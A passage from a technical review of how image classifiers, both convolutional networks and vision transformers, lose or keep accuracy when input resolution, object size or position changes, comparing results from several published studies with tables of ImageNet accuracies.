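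Enlarging a picture can also reduce accuracy when it pushes part of the picture out of the frame. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trimmed between 6 and 60 pixels from the width and height of 50,000 ImageNet pictures and stretched the remainder back to the original size. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 85.83% on the original pictures to 74.97% after the largest trim, and AlexNet's fell from 71.59% to 58.62%. Touvron and colleagues' networks gained accuracy from moderate enlargement, but in their tests the input array grew and the network still received the whole view. Hu and Shi's procedure discards the edges, so the losses they measured combine the effects of larger objects and missing content.

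Hu and Shi's starting accuracies are also suspiciously high. AlexNet gets 71.55% on their unaltered pictures, 15 points more than the 56.55% it gets on the standard validation images in Liu and colleagues' tests. Hu and Shi's pictures may include some that the networks had trained on, in which case the size of the decline could differ on new photographs, though all six of their networks lose accuracy as the trim grows.

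### Separating detail loss from mismatch

Networks trained on 32-pixel images do much better than 19.64%, so a lack of information in such small images is not the main problem. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, reduced every ImageNet picture to 64, 32 and 16 pixels a side, kept all 1,000 classes, and trained networks from scratch at each size. They used Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets. Their best networks reached 67.7% accuracy at 64 pixels, 59.0% at 32 and 40.1% at 16. The 32-pixel result is about equal to AlexNet's on full-size ImageNet in 2012, with roughly a fiftieth of the pixels.

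The next table sets these results beside those of the networks trained at 224 pixels.

| How the network meets the small image | 32 pixels | 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained at 224, image fed directly | 4.5% (Liu and colleagues) | 29.4% (Touvron and colleagues) |
| The same, last layers refitted | – | 41.7% (Touvron and colleagues) |
| ResNet-50 trained at 224, image enlarged to 224 | 19.6% (Liu and colleagues) | 49.2% (Liu and colleagues) |
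| ResNet-50 trained at the small size | – | 63.2% (Touvron and colleagues) |
| Wide ResNet trained at the small size | 59.0% (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | 67.7% (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) |

A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels loses 47.6 points when it receives 64-pixel images directly, while one trained at 64 pixels scores only 13.8 points below the full-size result. Train-test mismatch therefore accounts for about 34 points, more than two thirds of the loss. The pattern is similar at 32 pixels, where ResNet-50 loses 55.5 points on enlarged images and a network trained for the small size avoids about 40 points of that loss. Liu and colleagues scored 61.8%, slightly better than the Wide ResNet, with a part of their own network that they had built and trained for 32-pixel inputs.

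These subtractions are rough. A Wide ResNet differs from ResNet-50 in that its layers end in an 8 by 8 grid at all three image sizes, whereas ResNet-50 reduces a 32-pixel image to a single cell. Chrabaszcz and colleagues squeezed the whole photograph into a square, distorting its proportions, while Touvron and colleagues took a central crop. Accuracy on the small images was also still rising with the size of the network: at 32 pixels, going from 9.5 million weights to 37.1 million cut the error from 45.4% to 41.0%. The small images therefore contain enough information to reach at least the accuracies in the table, and perhaps higher ones.

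ResNet-50 gets only 19.6% accuracy on the enlarged images, even though they have the right object size and the right grid, and another network can recover about 60% from the same pixels. The mismatch is in texture, because the kernels learned their weights on sharp photographs and ordinary training does not prepare them for smooth ones like these.

The loss of detail affects some classes more than others. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ranked the 1,000 classes by top-5 accuracy for one of their 32-pixel networks. The trolleybus came first with 100%, the sloth bear was 250th with 88%, the bulbul (a songbird) was 500th with 80%, and the plastic bag came last with 26%. They also compared six standard methods of shrinking the images, and five gave nearly equal results. The sixth, nearest-neighbour sampling, did worst. It copies single pixels and ignores those in between, so it aliases fine patterns.

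Torralba (*Visual Neuroscience*, 2009) found that people can identify the kind of scene in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and name four or five of its objects with 80% accuracy, even though some of those objects are unrecognisable when cut out of the scene. A 2011 blog post on the same experiments, xcorr's *how many pixels make an object like 30*, reports that observers reached 75% on outdoor scenes at 16 by 16 pixels and were often above chance at 4 by 4.

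The number of pixels that people need depends heavily on the task. For handwritten digits it is tiny. Clark and Clark (2019), in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*, collected 10,000 human answers on digits reduced to between 1 and 28 pixels wide, and displayed all of them at the same physical size. The error rate followed an S-shaped curve in the image width x:

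error = 1 / (1 + e^(0.95x − 6.5)).

By this formula, people get half the digits wrong at a width of about 7 pixels and about 5% wrong at 10 pixels. Testers could also answer that they did not recognise the digit, which counted as an error. Clark and Clark did not try to recruit a representative group of testers.

Neither human result sets an upper limit on ImageNet accuracy, because naming a kitchen or the digit 7 is much easier than telling apart 120 breeds of dog, and a scene supplies context that a close-up of one object lacks. The human results do show that people can recognise a picture that has lost nearly all its pixels, without any special training on small pictures. Networks may rely on fine detail more than people do, which would fit the finding in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) that removing fine detail from images brings vision models'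 behaviour closer to people's.

### One-pixel changes

Accuracy can hold steady while individual answers flip. Azulay and Weiss looked for such flips by changing a picture as little as possible. They took six pretrained networks, three from the software package Keras and three from PyTorch, and gave each one 1,000 random ImageNet pictures under four protocols:

- *Crop.* They cut a random square from the photograph, as the random resized crop does, and resized it to 224 pixels. They then moved the square by one pixel diagonally and repeated the step.
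- *Black frame.* They moved the shrunken 100-pixel picture by one pixel inside its black frame.
- *Filled frame.* This was the same shift, but with colours from nearby pixels in place of the black.
- *Size change.* The small picture stayed in place on black and grew by one pixel.

People cannot see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs, but the networks' top label often changed. The table gives the share of changed labels for two of the protocols and shows how much this share depends on which package the weights came from.

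| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black frame, PyTorch | Black frame, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8% | – | 19% | – |

Some, but probably not all, of these flips are between two labels that were almost tied. For PyTorch's ResNet-50, the probability of the original top label changed by an average of 0.04 under the crop protocol and 0.086 in the black frame. Azulay and Weiss also point out that they applied one fixed change to every image, rather than searching for a change that would fool the network, as an attacker would.

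The networks became less stable as the picture inside the frame got smaller. When Azulay and Weiss varied its size, shifting or enlarging the picture by one pixel changed the label about 10% of the time for pictures close to 220 pixels, and about 30% of the time for the more modern networks when the picture was close to 100 pixels. They attribute the rise to the networks having rarely trained on objects that small. However, shrinking the picture also adds black around it, and the size experiment alone cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

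Azulay and Weiss also tested this idea with the crop protocol, which involves no black pixels and closely resembles training. They measured how typical each picture was by taking the 2,048 pooled values that ResNet-50 computes for it, finding the ten training images with the most similar values, and averaging the correlations. Close-ups of a dog's face have many similar images in the training set, while a dog photographed from afar among other objects has few. The chance of a flip was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30% for the least typical. The results were almost the same for three different networks.

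This supports their view that networks learn stability only for pictures like those they trained on, but difficulty could also explain the result. Unusual pictures are harder to classify, and a network with low confidence in its answer will change it more easily for any reason. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in a picture also predicts how stable other networks are on it, though more weakly than typicality does. Their second measure, the shift in probability, doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the softmax output hardly moves when confidence is close to 100%. A high-confidence answer therefore looks stable even if the underlying scores have shifted as much as they would for a low-confidence one.

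Antialiasing, or blurring a feature map before a stride discards part of it, helps only partly. Azulay and Weiss repeated their tests on networks that Richard Zhang had antialiased and then trained on ImageNet. Shifting a small picture by one pixel within a frame still changed the label about 15% of the time. Under the crop protocol, the networks were stable on typical pictures, but their labels changed up to 20% of the time on the least typical ones. These results are roughly what one would expect if the ReLU restores some of the high frequencies that the blur removes.

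### Objects pasted at different sizes

A small photograph in a black frame does not look like a normal photograph. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) built a more natural test, in which the object changes size but the background still fills the picture. Their dataset, SI-Score, consists of objects cut out of real photographs and pasted onto others. They used 614 objects from 62 classes that correspond to ImageNet labels, excluding any that were hidden behind something or cut off by the edge of the photograph. The 867 backgrounds are nature photographs with no prominent object.

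For the size test, each object stands upright in the centre of two different backgrounds and covers from 1% to 100% of the picture's area, in steps of 1%. That would make 122,800 pictures, but Djolonga and colleagues kept only those with at least 95% of the object inside the frame, and the published set has 92,884. This rule probably removes long, thin objects at the largest sizes, so the mix of objects may differ somewhat between large and small sizes. Separate sets vary the object's position (479,184 pictures) and its rotation (39,540).

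Some of the pasted objects are much smaller than objects in ImageNet usually are. A square object that covers 1% of the image's area is a tenth as wide as the image.

Djolonga and colleagues used the set to test whether more training data makes a network less sensitive to object size. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which has 101 layers and triple the width, on between 1.28 million and 13 million labelled images, then trained each further on ImageNet. For each network, they divided the accuracy at each object size by the best accuracy at any size. These ratios varied less across sizes as the training set grew. The improvement was largest for objects covering 10% to 20% of the picture, or about a third to just under half of its width, and was greater for the bigger network.

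Because the measure is a ratio, it does not show how accurate the networks were. The extra images may have shown more objects at small sizes, or they may have helped the networks learn features that work better at any size, but the result does not show which. Changing the test resolution altered results on other benchmarks in the same study, but those benchmarks involve more than object size.

Djolonga and colleagues also used SI-Score to compare two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with group normalisation and one with batch normalisation. The model with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects, and the model with batch normalisation was more accurate on large ones. Group normalisation computes its mean and variance from the image being classified, whereas batch normalisation at test time uses values stored from training. Those stored values might well fit an image poorly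 when it shows a small object against a wide background. This explanation is a guess, because Djolonga and colleagues did not investigate the reason.

### Looking for the cause

With the weights fixed, a test can show that a change to the image caused a change in the answer, but not which property of the network is responsible, because the test doesn't vary architecture and training separately. For example, the two ResNet-50s in the one-pixel tests share a basic design and a stride of 32, so the sampling argument applies to both. Yet a one-pixel shift in the black frame changed the label 20% of the time in one and 29% in the other. The nine-point difference comes from something besides the basic design, such as the training recipe or a detail of the implementation.

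Azulay and Weiss trained a separate classifier on the output of each of many intermediate layers and measured how often a one-pixel shift under the crop protocol changed its label. The label changed less than 5% of the time for classifiers on the early layers, and the rate rose with depth. This fits the idea that each round of striding and ReLU adds some instability.

Liu and colleagues studied the same question by dividing networks into five blocks and comparing the features each block computed for 32-pixel and 224-pixel versions of the same pictures. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar a block's features are for every pair of pictures, then compares the pattern of similarities between the two versions. It runs from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. The early blocks differed most between the two sizes, and the last block also differed markedly.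 Liu and colleagues conclude that the early layers' sensitivity causes the loss of accuracy.

The refitting experiment of Touvron and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since new final layers recovered only 12 of the 34 points that training at 64 pixels recovers. But a large change in early features is not necessarily harmful. Blurring inevitably changes how edges and textures look, and later layers could in principle have learned to compensate. Similarity scores for a fixed network do not show whether they could have.

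Azulay and Weiss tested whether strides cause instability by training two networks modelled on AlexNet, one with strides and one without. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel pictures in ten classes, which are small enough to make a network without strides practical. Both networks reached about 80% accuracy. When they shifted a shrunken picture within a black frame, the network without strides was perfectly stable, even at sizes absent from its training, and the network with strides was not. This shows that striding is a cause of instability under shifts, but not that removing strides would help a network recognise objects at new sizes. A network can be perfectly stable under shifts and still give a small dog the same wrong label wherever it appears in the frame.

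## Vision transformers tested at unfamiliar resolutions

Vision transformers avoid the repeated striding that destabilises convolutional networks, but a larger input gives them more tokens than they had in training. With 16-pixel patches, increasing the input from 224 to 896 pixels per side enlarges the grid from 14 by 14 to 56 by 56 patches, which gives sixteen times as many tokens.

The user then has to choose positions for the new patches. *Interpolation* rescales the 56 positions along each side to the original range of 1 to 14, so neighbouring patches are a quarter of a step apart. *Extrapolation* keeps the step at one and continues the positions to 56, although the network was trained only on positions up to 14. Learned position embeddings allow only interpolation. The softmax also spreads attention over more tokens, which Bruce's multiplier λ is meant to offset.

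### Eleven classifiers at up to sixteen times their training tokens

Bruce tested the multiplier on eleven public ImageNet classifiers from timm, a library of pretrained image models. Nine were trained at 224 pixels and two at 256. Bruce kept the weights fixed and ran each model at its training size, then on larger inputs that gave it roughly two, four, eight and sixteen times as many tokens. The largest inputs were 896 pixels wide, or 1,024 for the two models trained at 256.

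The test images were either enlarged crops, which add tokens but no detail, or resized originals, which keep whatever detail the photograph has. Both show the same view with objects at the same apparent size, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the extra detail helps.

DeiT-S, a small transformer with 22 million weights, has an accuracy of 79.9% at 224 pixels. On resized originals, its accuracy is 79.6% at 320 pixels, 75.8% at 448, 64.0% at 640 and 41.2% at 896. On enlarged crops, it is 31.3% at 896 pixels, so the extra detail in the originals adds about ten points at that size.

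The next table gives top-1 accuracy (%) at the largest size. The rescaled models multiply every attention score by λ, about 1.5 at that size. The last two columns give the share of lost accuracy that rescaling recovers.

| Model | Training size | Crops, unchanged | Crops, rescaled | Gain on originals | Recovered, crops | Recovered, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 31.3 | 53.2 | +18.8 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
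| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 59.7 | 67.1 | +6.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8 | 64.9 | 67.8 | +2.8 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4 | 48.5 | 61.4 | +10.8 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1 | 46.3 | 45.6 | +2.4 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 | +0.6 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| RoPE ViT-S | 81.2 | 24.3 | 37.5 | +15.9 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| RoPE ViT-B | 83.7 | 56.9 | 67.4 | +9.1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
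| RoPE-Mixed ViT-B | 83.8 | 49.6 | 63.2 | +11.6 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ViT-M, 4 registers | 83.5 | 60.9 | 65.0 | +4.4 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| ViT-Betwixt, 4 registers | 83.7 | 52.3 | 55.6 | +3.4 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The unchanged models lose between 14 and 57 points of accuracy on enlarged crops. When a recipe comes in more than one size (S, B or L for small, base or large), the smallest model loses the most. Rescaling recovers a median of 23% of the lost accuracy on crops and 33% on originals, and no model regains the accuracy it had at its training size.

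The models do much better with about twice as many tokens as in training. Even without the correction, seven of the eleven beat their training-size accuracy on resized originals, a known benefit of testing on slightly larger images.

Most of the resized originals lack full detail at high resolutions because most ImageNet photographs are small. Only 4,257 of the 50,000 validation images have full detail at 448 pixels, and only 448 images have it at 896 pixels. On those 448 images, rescaling improved the six models with learned position embeddings by an average of 5.7 points, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 12.0.

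### The model that got worse

Multiplying AugReg2 ViT-B's scores by λ lowers its accuracy on enlarged crops by 2.2 points at eight times the tokens and by 0.8 points at sixteen times. On resized originals, the same correction raises accuracy by 2.4 points at the largest size.

λ probably doesn't help AugReg2 ViT-B because it is too strong for this model. Attention heads whose top patches lead the others by a wide margin need a smaller multiplier, and this model has the widest median margin of the six that Bruce measured. On 10,000 enlarged crops that Bruce had not used to choose the multiplier, the model scores 46.6% both unchanged and with λ, but 52.8% with a multiplier of 1.2.

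That value is close to √λ. Bruce compared the two rules on five of the models, and λ was more accurate on four of them. Its average lead was 1.2 points (interval −2.9 to 4.9), so the comparison does not settle which rule is better for public models. In 15 small transformers trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, λ was more accurate in all 60 comparisons.

Bruce also tried the other correction, adding ln 16 to the scores of the class token and the registers only. Of the seven models tested, four improved: AugReg2 ViT-B by 19.6 points, DeiT-S by 16.4, ViT-Betwixt by 8.8 and AugReg ViT-S by 3.2. The correction lowered the other three by between 1.5 and 2.2 points. The four that improved are also the ones that lose the most without any correction, but seven models are too few to establish a general rule.

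Bruce also tested how much of the loss comes from the number of tokens alone, by repeating every patch token sixteen times inside the network and changing nothing else. The seven models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points, compared with between 19 and 48 when the images were actually enlarged. Most of the loss must therefore come from other effects of enlargement, such as each patch covering a sixteenth of its former area of the scene, or unfamiliar position embeddings.

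It also makes the 19.6-point gain in AugReg2 ViT-B hard to explain. The correction exactly cancels the effect of repeated tokens, but that model lost only 4.5 points from repetition. Bruce does not explain why λ helps beyond countering the thinning of attention.

### Position encodings compared

The eleven models differ in both training recipe and position encoding, so comparing them cannot show which encoding works best on larger images. Three groups have trained transformers that differ only in position encoding, all on ImageNet at 224 pixels.

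In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) trained base-size transformers with ten position encodings. For each encoding, they tried eight training configurations and tested the best model at image sizes from 64 to 1,024 pixels. In *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026) also used base-size models and tested them from 224 to 1,024 pixels. In *nD-RoPE*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers from 160 to 1,024 pixels.

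Most newer encodings act on the attention scores instead of adding a vector to each token. A transformer computes a score by multiplying one token's query vector with another token's key vector. *Rotary encoding*, or RoPE, rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, so the score depends on the offset between the tokens. The axial version uses half of each vector for horizontal position and half for vertical. nD-RoPE measures position along three directions 120 degrees apart, so it does not favour the horizontal and vertical axes.

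*LookHere* limits eight of the twelve attention heads in each layer of a base-size transformer to patches in one direction, such as above or to the lower left, within a field of view of 180, 90 or 45 degrees. The other four heads can attend everywhere. Every attention score also falls with the distance between the two patches.

The *parabolic encoding* makes the score a sum of three terms:

S = ⟨a, Δ²⟩ + ⟨b, Δ⟩ + ⟨q, k⟩,

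where Δ is the offset between the two patches after a learned projection, and q and k are the query and key. The network computes a and b from the token that is attending. Because a is never positive, the first term lowers the score with distance, while b favours a direction. A token can therefore look far away or stay local, depending on its content.

The table gives top-1 accuracy (%) on the ImageNet validation images. The second column shows what the experimenters adjusted at the larger sizes without retraining. YaRN, a method from language models, rescales the rotation frequencies for longer inputs.

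| Encoding | Adjustment | Study | 224 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | interpolated | Fuller and colleagues | 79.5 | 75.9 | 66.0 | 55.7 |
| Learned absolute | interpolated | Øhrstrøm and colleagues | 79.2 | 75.1 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Learned absolute | interpolated | Li and colleagues | 80.5 | 75.4 | 64.5 | 51.0 |
| Axial rotary | frequency tuned | Fuller and colleagues | 80.4 | 79.2 | 71.3 | 51.4 |
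| Axial rotary | none | Øhrstrøm and colleagues | 80.3 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 42.3 |
| Axial rotary | interpolated | Øhrstrøm and colleagues | 80.3 | 77.6 | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| Axial rotary | none | Li and colleagues | 80.9 | 76.1 | 53.9 | 20.6 |
| Axial rotary | YaRN | Li and colleagues | 80.9 | 78.5 | 68.3 | 48.0 |
| LookHere, 45° | distance penalty tuned | Fuller and colleagues | 81.1 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
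| LookHere | none | Øhrstrøm and colleagues | 80.5 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 64.4 |
| Parabolic | none | Øhrstrøm and colleagues | 80.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 74.9 |
| Parabolic | interpolated | Øhrstrøm and colleagues | 80.6 | 76.5 | 66.4 | 54.8 |
| nD-RoPE | none | Li and colleagues | 81.1 | 79.5 | 66.1 | 35.5 |
| nD-RoPE | YaRN | Li and colleagues | 81.1 | 81.3 | 77.2 | 68.5 |

The models' accuracies are within two points of one another at 224 pixels but range from 20.6% to 74.9% at 1,024. Accuracy at the training resolution is therefore almost no guide to accuracy at a much larger one.

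The old method of interpolating learned embeddings gives similar results in all three studies, between 51% and 57% at 1,024 pixels. Rotary encoding does better at 512 pixels. At 1,024 pixels its results range from 20.6% to 59.8%, depending on the study and the adjustment, and it beats learned embeddings only when its positions are interpolated too.

These differences affect some of the main claims. Fuller and colleagues report that LookHere beats rotary encoding by 21.7 points at 1,024 pixels. But the best of the older encodings at that size was 2D-ALiBi, which lowers attention scores with distance regardless of direction. It reached 63.6%, 9.5 points behind LookHere.

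Øhrstrøm and colleagues report that the parabolic encoding beats LookHere by 10.5 points at the same size, even when each encoding gets whichever treatment of positions suits it better. However, their LookHere model scored 64.4%, while Fuller and colleagues got 73.2% from their best version. That is less than two points behind the parabolic encoding. The two groups trained for different lengths of time, and only Fuller and colleagues tuned the distance penalty at each test size, so the true gap between the two encodings could be small or large.

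Without YaRN, nD-RoPE's accuracy falls to 35.5% at 1,024 pixels, below that of interpolated learned embeddings. The adjustment raises it to 68.5%, 15 points above any other rotary encoding that Li and colleagues tested.

Parts of a position encoding that matter for larger images can have little effect on accuracy at the training size. When Fuller and colleagues retrained the 90-degree version of LookHere without its distance penalties, accuracy fell by 0.8 points at 224 pixels and by 27 at 1,024, from 71.6% to 44.4%. Letting the directed heads attend outside their field of view lowered accuracy by 1.3 points at 224 pixels and 31 at 1,024. Øhrstrøm and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed the distance term from a small parabolic model, whose accuracy at 1,024 pixels fell from 69.8% to 30.1%.

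Distance penalties may help because the limit on softmax weights holds only while the scores stay within a fixed range. A penalty that grows with distance widens that range as the grid grows, so distant patches receive little weight. Interpolation would undo this by squeezing the distances back to their training range. In Øhrstrøm and colleagues' tests at 1,024 pixels, interpolation lowered accuracy by 20.1 points with the parabolic encoding and 5.4 with LookHere, but raised it by 17.5 with axial rotary encoding. None of the three groups tested this explanation directly.

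### ImageNet-HR and images with real detail

Enlarging ImageNet's small photographs to 1,024 pixels adds interpolated pixels, which might by themselves confuse a classifier. To avoid this, Fuller and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-HR. They collected five photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, nearly all from Flickr and Unsplash, and cropped each by hand to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

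They also checked the labels in five rounds, reviewing every image on which two pretrained models disagreed with the label. They consulted someone with wildlife expertise and gave some images more than one correct label. Models score higher on this set than on the standard one, probably because its labels are less ambiguous. With 5,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 0.4 percentage points.

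The larger images did not help much. The model with learned embeddings scored 88.3% on ImageNet-HR at 224 pixels, 88.8% at 320 and 65.1% at 1,024. Its accuracy fell 23.1 points from 224 to 1,024 pixels, compared with 23.8 on the standard images, so interpolated pixels explain almost none of the loss. LookHere with a 45-degree view scored 89.5% at 224 pixels, 90.3% at 320 and 80.5% at 1,024, so even this model classified photographs better after they had lost about 95% of their pixels than at full size.

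Fuller and colleagues grouped the standard validation images by object size and found that larger inputs helped images with small objects much more than others. This fits the idea that a small object benefits from covering more patches, while a large one ends up bigger than the objects seen in training.

### Flat scores from retrained classifiers

In a 2026 table, the accuracies of DINOv2 and DINOv3, image models that Meta trained without labels, stay nearly flat across input resolutions from 256 to 768 pixels. These models produce features instead of class labels, so the experimenters added a linear head, a single layer of weights that turns features into labels, and trained a new one at each resolution. The results therefore show that the features remain usable at every size tested, but not that a classifier with fixed weights would keep its accuracy.

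Even brief retraining can hide the accuracy lost to a change in resolution. Fuller and colleagues' model with learned embeddings scored 79.0% when moved from 224 to 384 pixels without retraining, and 81.5% after five more epochs at 384. That retraining updated the whole network, so it is a stronger remedy than training a new linear head. Touvron and colleagues' refit of ResNet-50's last layers, which recovered 12 points at 64 pixels, is more like training a new head.

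Bruce's attention measurements also suggest that DINOv2 processes large images differently from small ones. The share of attention that its registers receive barely changes between 224 and 336 pixels, but falls steadily above 518 pixels, the largest size in its training.

### Comparison with convolutional networks

Transformers and convolutional networks can be compared fairly when both receive the same directly enlarged images. The ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained at 224 pixels was 0.4 points less accurate at 448 pixels than at 224. On originals resized to 448 pixels, Bruce's unchanged DeiT-S lost 4.1 points, DeiT-B 2.2 and AugReg ViT-L 1.3.

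Convolution's apparent advantage depends on the network. Fuller and colleagues tested two sizes of ConvFormer, a convolutional network laid out like a transformer. At 448 pixels, the smaller one lost 4.0 percentage points of accuracy and the larger lost about 2. At 1,024 pixels, the smaller one fell from 82.9% to 17.6% and the larger from 84.6% to 37.5%, while the base-size transformer with learned embeddings still scored 55.7%.

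CAFormer is the closest comparison because it shares ConvFormer's layout but uses attention instead of convolution in its later layers. The version that matches the larger ConvFormer scored 85.3% at 224 pixels and 70.4% at 1,024 pixels, where it was nearly twice as accurate as ConvFormer. Attention therefore does not necessarily make a model less accurate on very large inputs. The difference may arise because attention can still connect parts of an object that are farther apart at high resolution, while a convolution's kernel covers a fixed number of cells.

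Attention doesn't guarantee this, however. BEiT v2 Large, a transformer that scored 88.0% at 224 pixels, fell to 40.5% at 512 and 5.2% at 1,024. In Fuller and colleagues' controlled comparison, the worst position encoding at 1,024 pixels scored 36.8%. It was a learned table of relative positions taken from the original BEiT.

Fewer results are available for smaller inputs. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' transformer with learned embeddings fell from 80.5% at 224 pixels to 76.1% at 160, and that of nD-RoPE fell from 81.1% to 77.1%. Fuller and colleagues found that LookHere still led on images as small as 64 pixels, but by a narrower margin. Both groups fed the small images in directly, so their results cannot be compared with the losses of convolutional networks on images that had been shrunk and then enlarged.

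## Training on randomly scaled crops

The tests so far changed the images given to a trained network. Engineers can also change the training, most simply by varying the size of objects in the training images while keeping the input resolution fixed. Random resized crop does this by enlarging a random part of each image to fill the network's input. Touvron and colleagues explain that the aim is to make the network invariant to a wider range of object sizes. If the same dog appears at many sizes under the same label, the network should learn to ignore size. A crop can enlarge an object relative to the whole image but can't shrink it, so random resized crop covers only part of the range.

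The crops may also vary less in detail than their sizes suggest. Van Noord and Postma (2016), in *Learning scale-variant and scale-invariant features for deep image classification*, use "scale" for the fineness of the detail in an image, so a blurred picture has a coarser scale whatever its pixel count. Resizing changes the number of pixels but may leave the detail unchanged, in which case the resized copies all have the same scale. If an object is 100 pixels wide in a 500 by 375 photograph, the largest square crop, once resized, shows it 60 pixels wide, and a crop of 8% of the area shows it 183 pixels wide, a threefold range. But the 183-pixel copy has no more detail than the original 100 pixels, so the detail varies by a factor of only 1.7.

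van Noord and Postma also expect ordinary networks to cope with varied sizes by learning separate filters for each size of the same feature. That uses up weights and makes overfitting more likely, which in their view limits the method to small changes of size.

### Separating size from position

Random resized crop changes both the size and the position of an object. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated the two effects by training ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on ImageNet with different kinds of crop. The table gives top-1 accuracy (%) on ordinary validation images.

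| Training crop | Size varies | Position varies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, always central | no | no | 63.49 |
| Random size, always central | yes | no | 67.84 |
| Fixed size, random position | no | yes | 67.93 |
| Picture shifted by up to 30%, fixed size | no | yes | 69.14 |
| Picture shifted by up to 30%, random size | yes | yes | 69.30 |
| Random resized crop | yes | yes | 70.05 |

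Varying only the size of the training pictures adds 4.4 points. But when the network already trains on shifted pictures, varying their size too adds only 0.16 points, barely more than the standard error of about 0.1. Shifts alone provide 86% of the gain from random resized crop.

ImageNet's photographs may explain this. Bouchacourt and colleagues located the main object in each training picture and found that the box around it covered from 31% to 74% of the image, but its centre was almost always near the middle. The photographs already show objects at many sizes, so shifting them adds more variety than enlarging them does.

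The mix of crop sizes also matters. Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range at 8% to 100% of the image's area but changed how often small crops appeared. Accuracy was 69.3% when the average crop covered 92% of the area, about 70% when it covered 54% to 69%, and 63.7% when it covered 16%. The last figure is about the same as with no augmentation, even though the range of crop sizes had not changed. They attribute the pattern to a trade-off in which small crops add variety but make objects much larger in training than in testing.

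All these accuracies were measured on photographs with ordinary object sizes, so they are weak evidence of robustness. To measure invariance, Bouchacourt and colleagues compared the features a network computes for a picture and for an enlarged copy, and divided the distance between them by the typical distance between the features of two unrelated pictures. They found that standard augmentation slightly increases invariance to shifts and "barely increases scale invariance". This measure is also limited, because the last layer's output could stay the same when the features change.

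### With and without random resized crop

Touvron and colleagues tested robustness more directly by retraining their ResNet-50s without random resized crop. They resized each photograph and cut a fixed-size square from a random position, so objects changed position but stayed nearly the same size. The table compares the two kinds of training by top-1 accuracy (%) on directly resized test images. In the last row, the networks trained on fixed-size crops received 440-pixel images.

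| Test size | Trained at 128, fixed-size crop | Trained at 128, random resized crop | Trained at 224, fixed-size crop | Trained at 224, random resized crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 70.8 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| 224 | 69.8 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| 384 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 33.6 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 76.6 |

Random resized crop helps most on large images. For the network trained at 224 pixels, the gain grows from 2.4 points at the training size to 9.5 at the largest. For the network trained at 128 pixels, it reaches 32 points. If the crops only made the network better overall, the gain would be about the same at every size, so the varied object sizes in training probably caused most of the extra gain on large images.

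On 64-pixel images the gain is between −0.4 and 1.3 points, as one would expect from crops that only enlarge objects. Random resized crop therefore makes networks robust to larger objects but barely improves robustness to smaller ones.

### Training on shrunken pictures

If cropping cannot show a network small objects, shrinking the training pictures might. Azulay and Weiss tried this on the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-50 networks with no augmentation, on pictures randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, or on pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. They then measured accuracy on test pictures of different sizes and how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label.

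Each kind of augmentation made the networks more stable mainly on pictures made the same way as their training pictures, within the same range of changes. Azulay and Weiss found no evidence that the networks had learned a general invariance to shifts. They plotted these results without listing the values, so the size of any small benefit outside the training range is unclear. Because a black border is easy to recognise, a network could also learn to treat framed pictures as a special case, which might make the benefit look narrower than it would be for small objects in natural scenes.

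Arar, Shamir and Bermano (2021), in *InAugment*, copied random patches from a picture, resized them and pasted them back at random positions, with the largest first so that it didn't cover the smaller ones. For a ResNet-50 with 224-pixel inputs, they resized three patches to 134, 80 and 48 pixels and pasted each with a probability of one half. If a patch contains a dog's head, the head appears at more than one size in the same picture. They combined this with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of rotations, colour changes and similar transformations, and compared the combination with AutoAugment alone.

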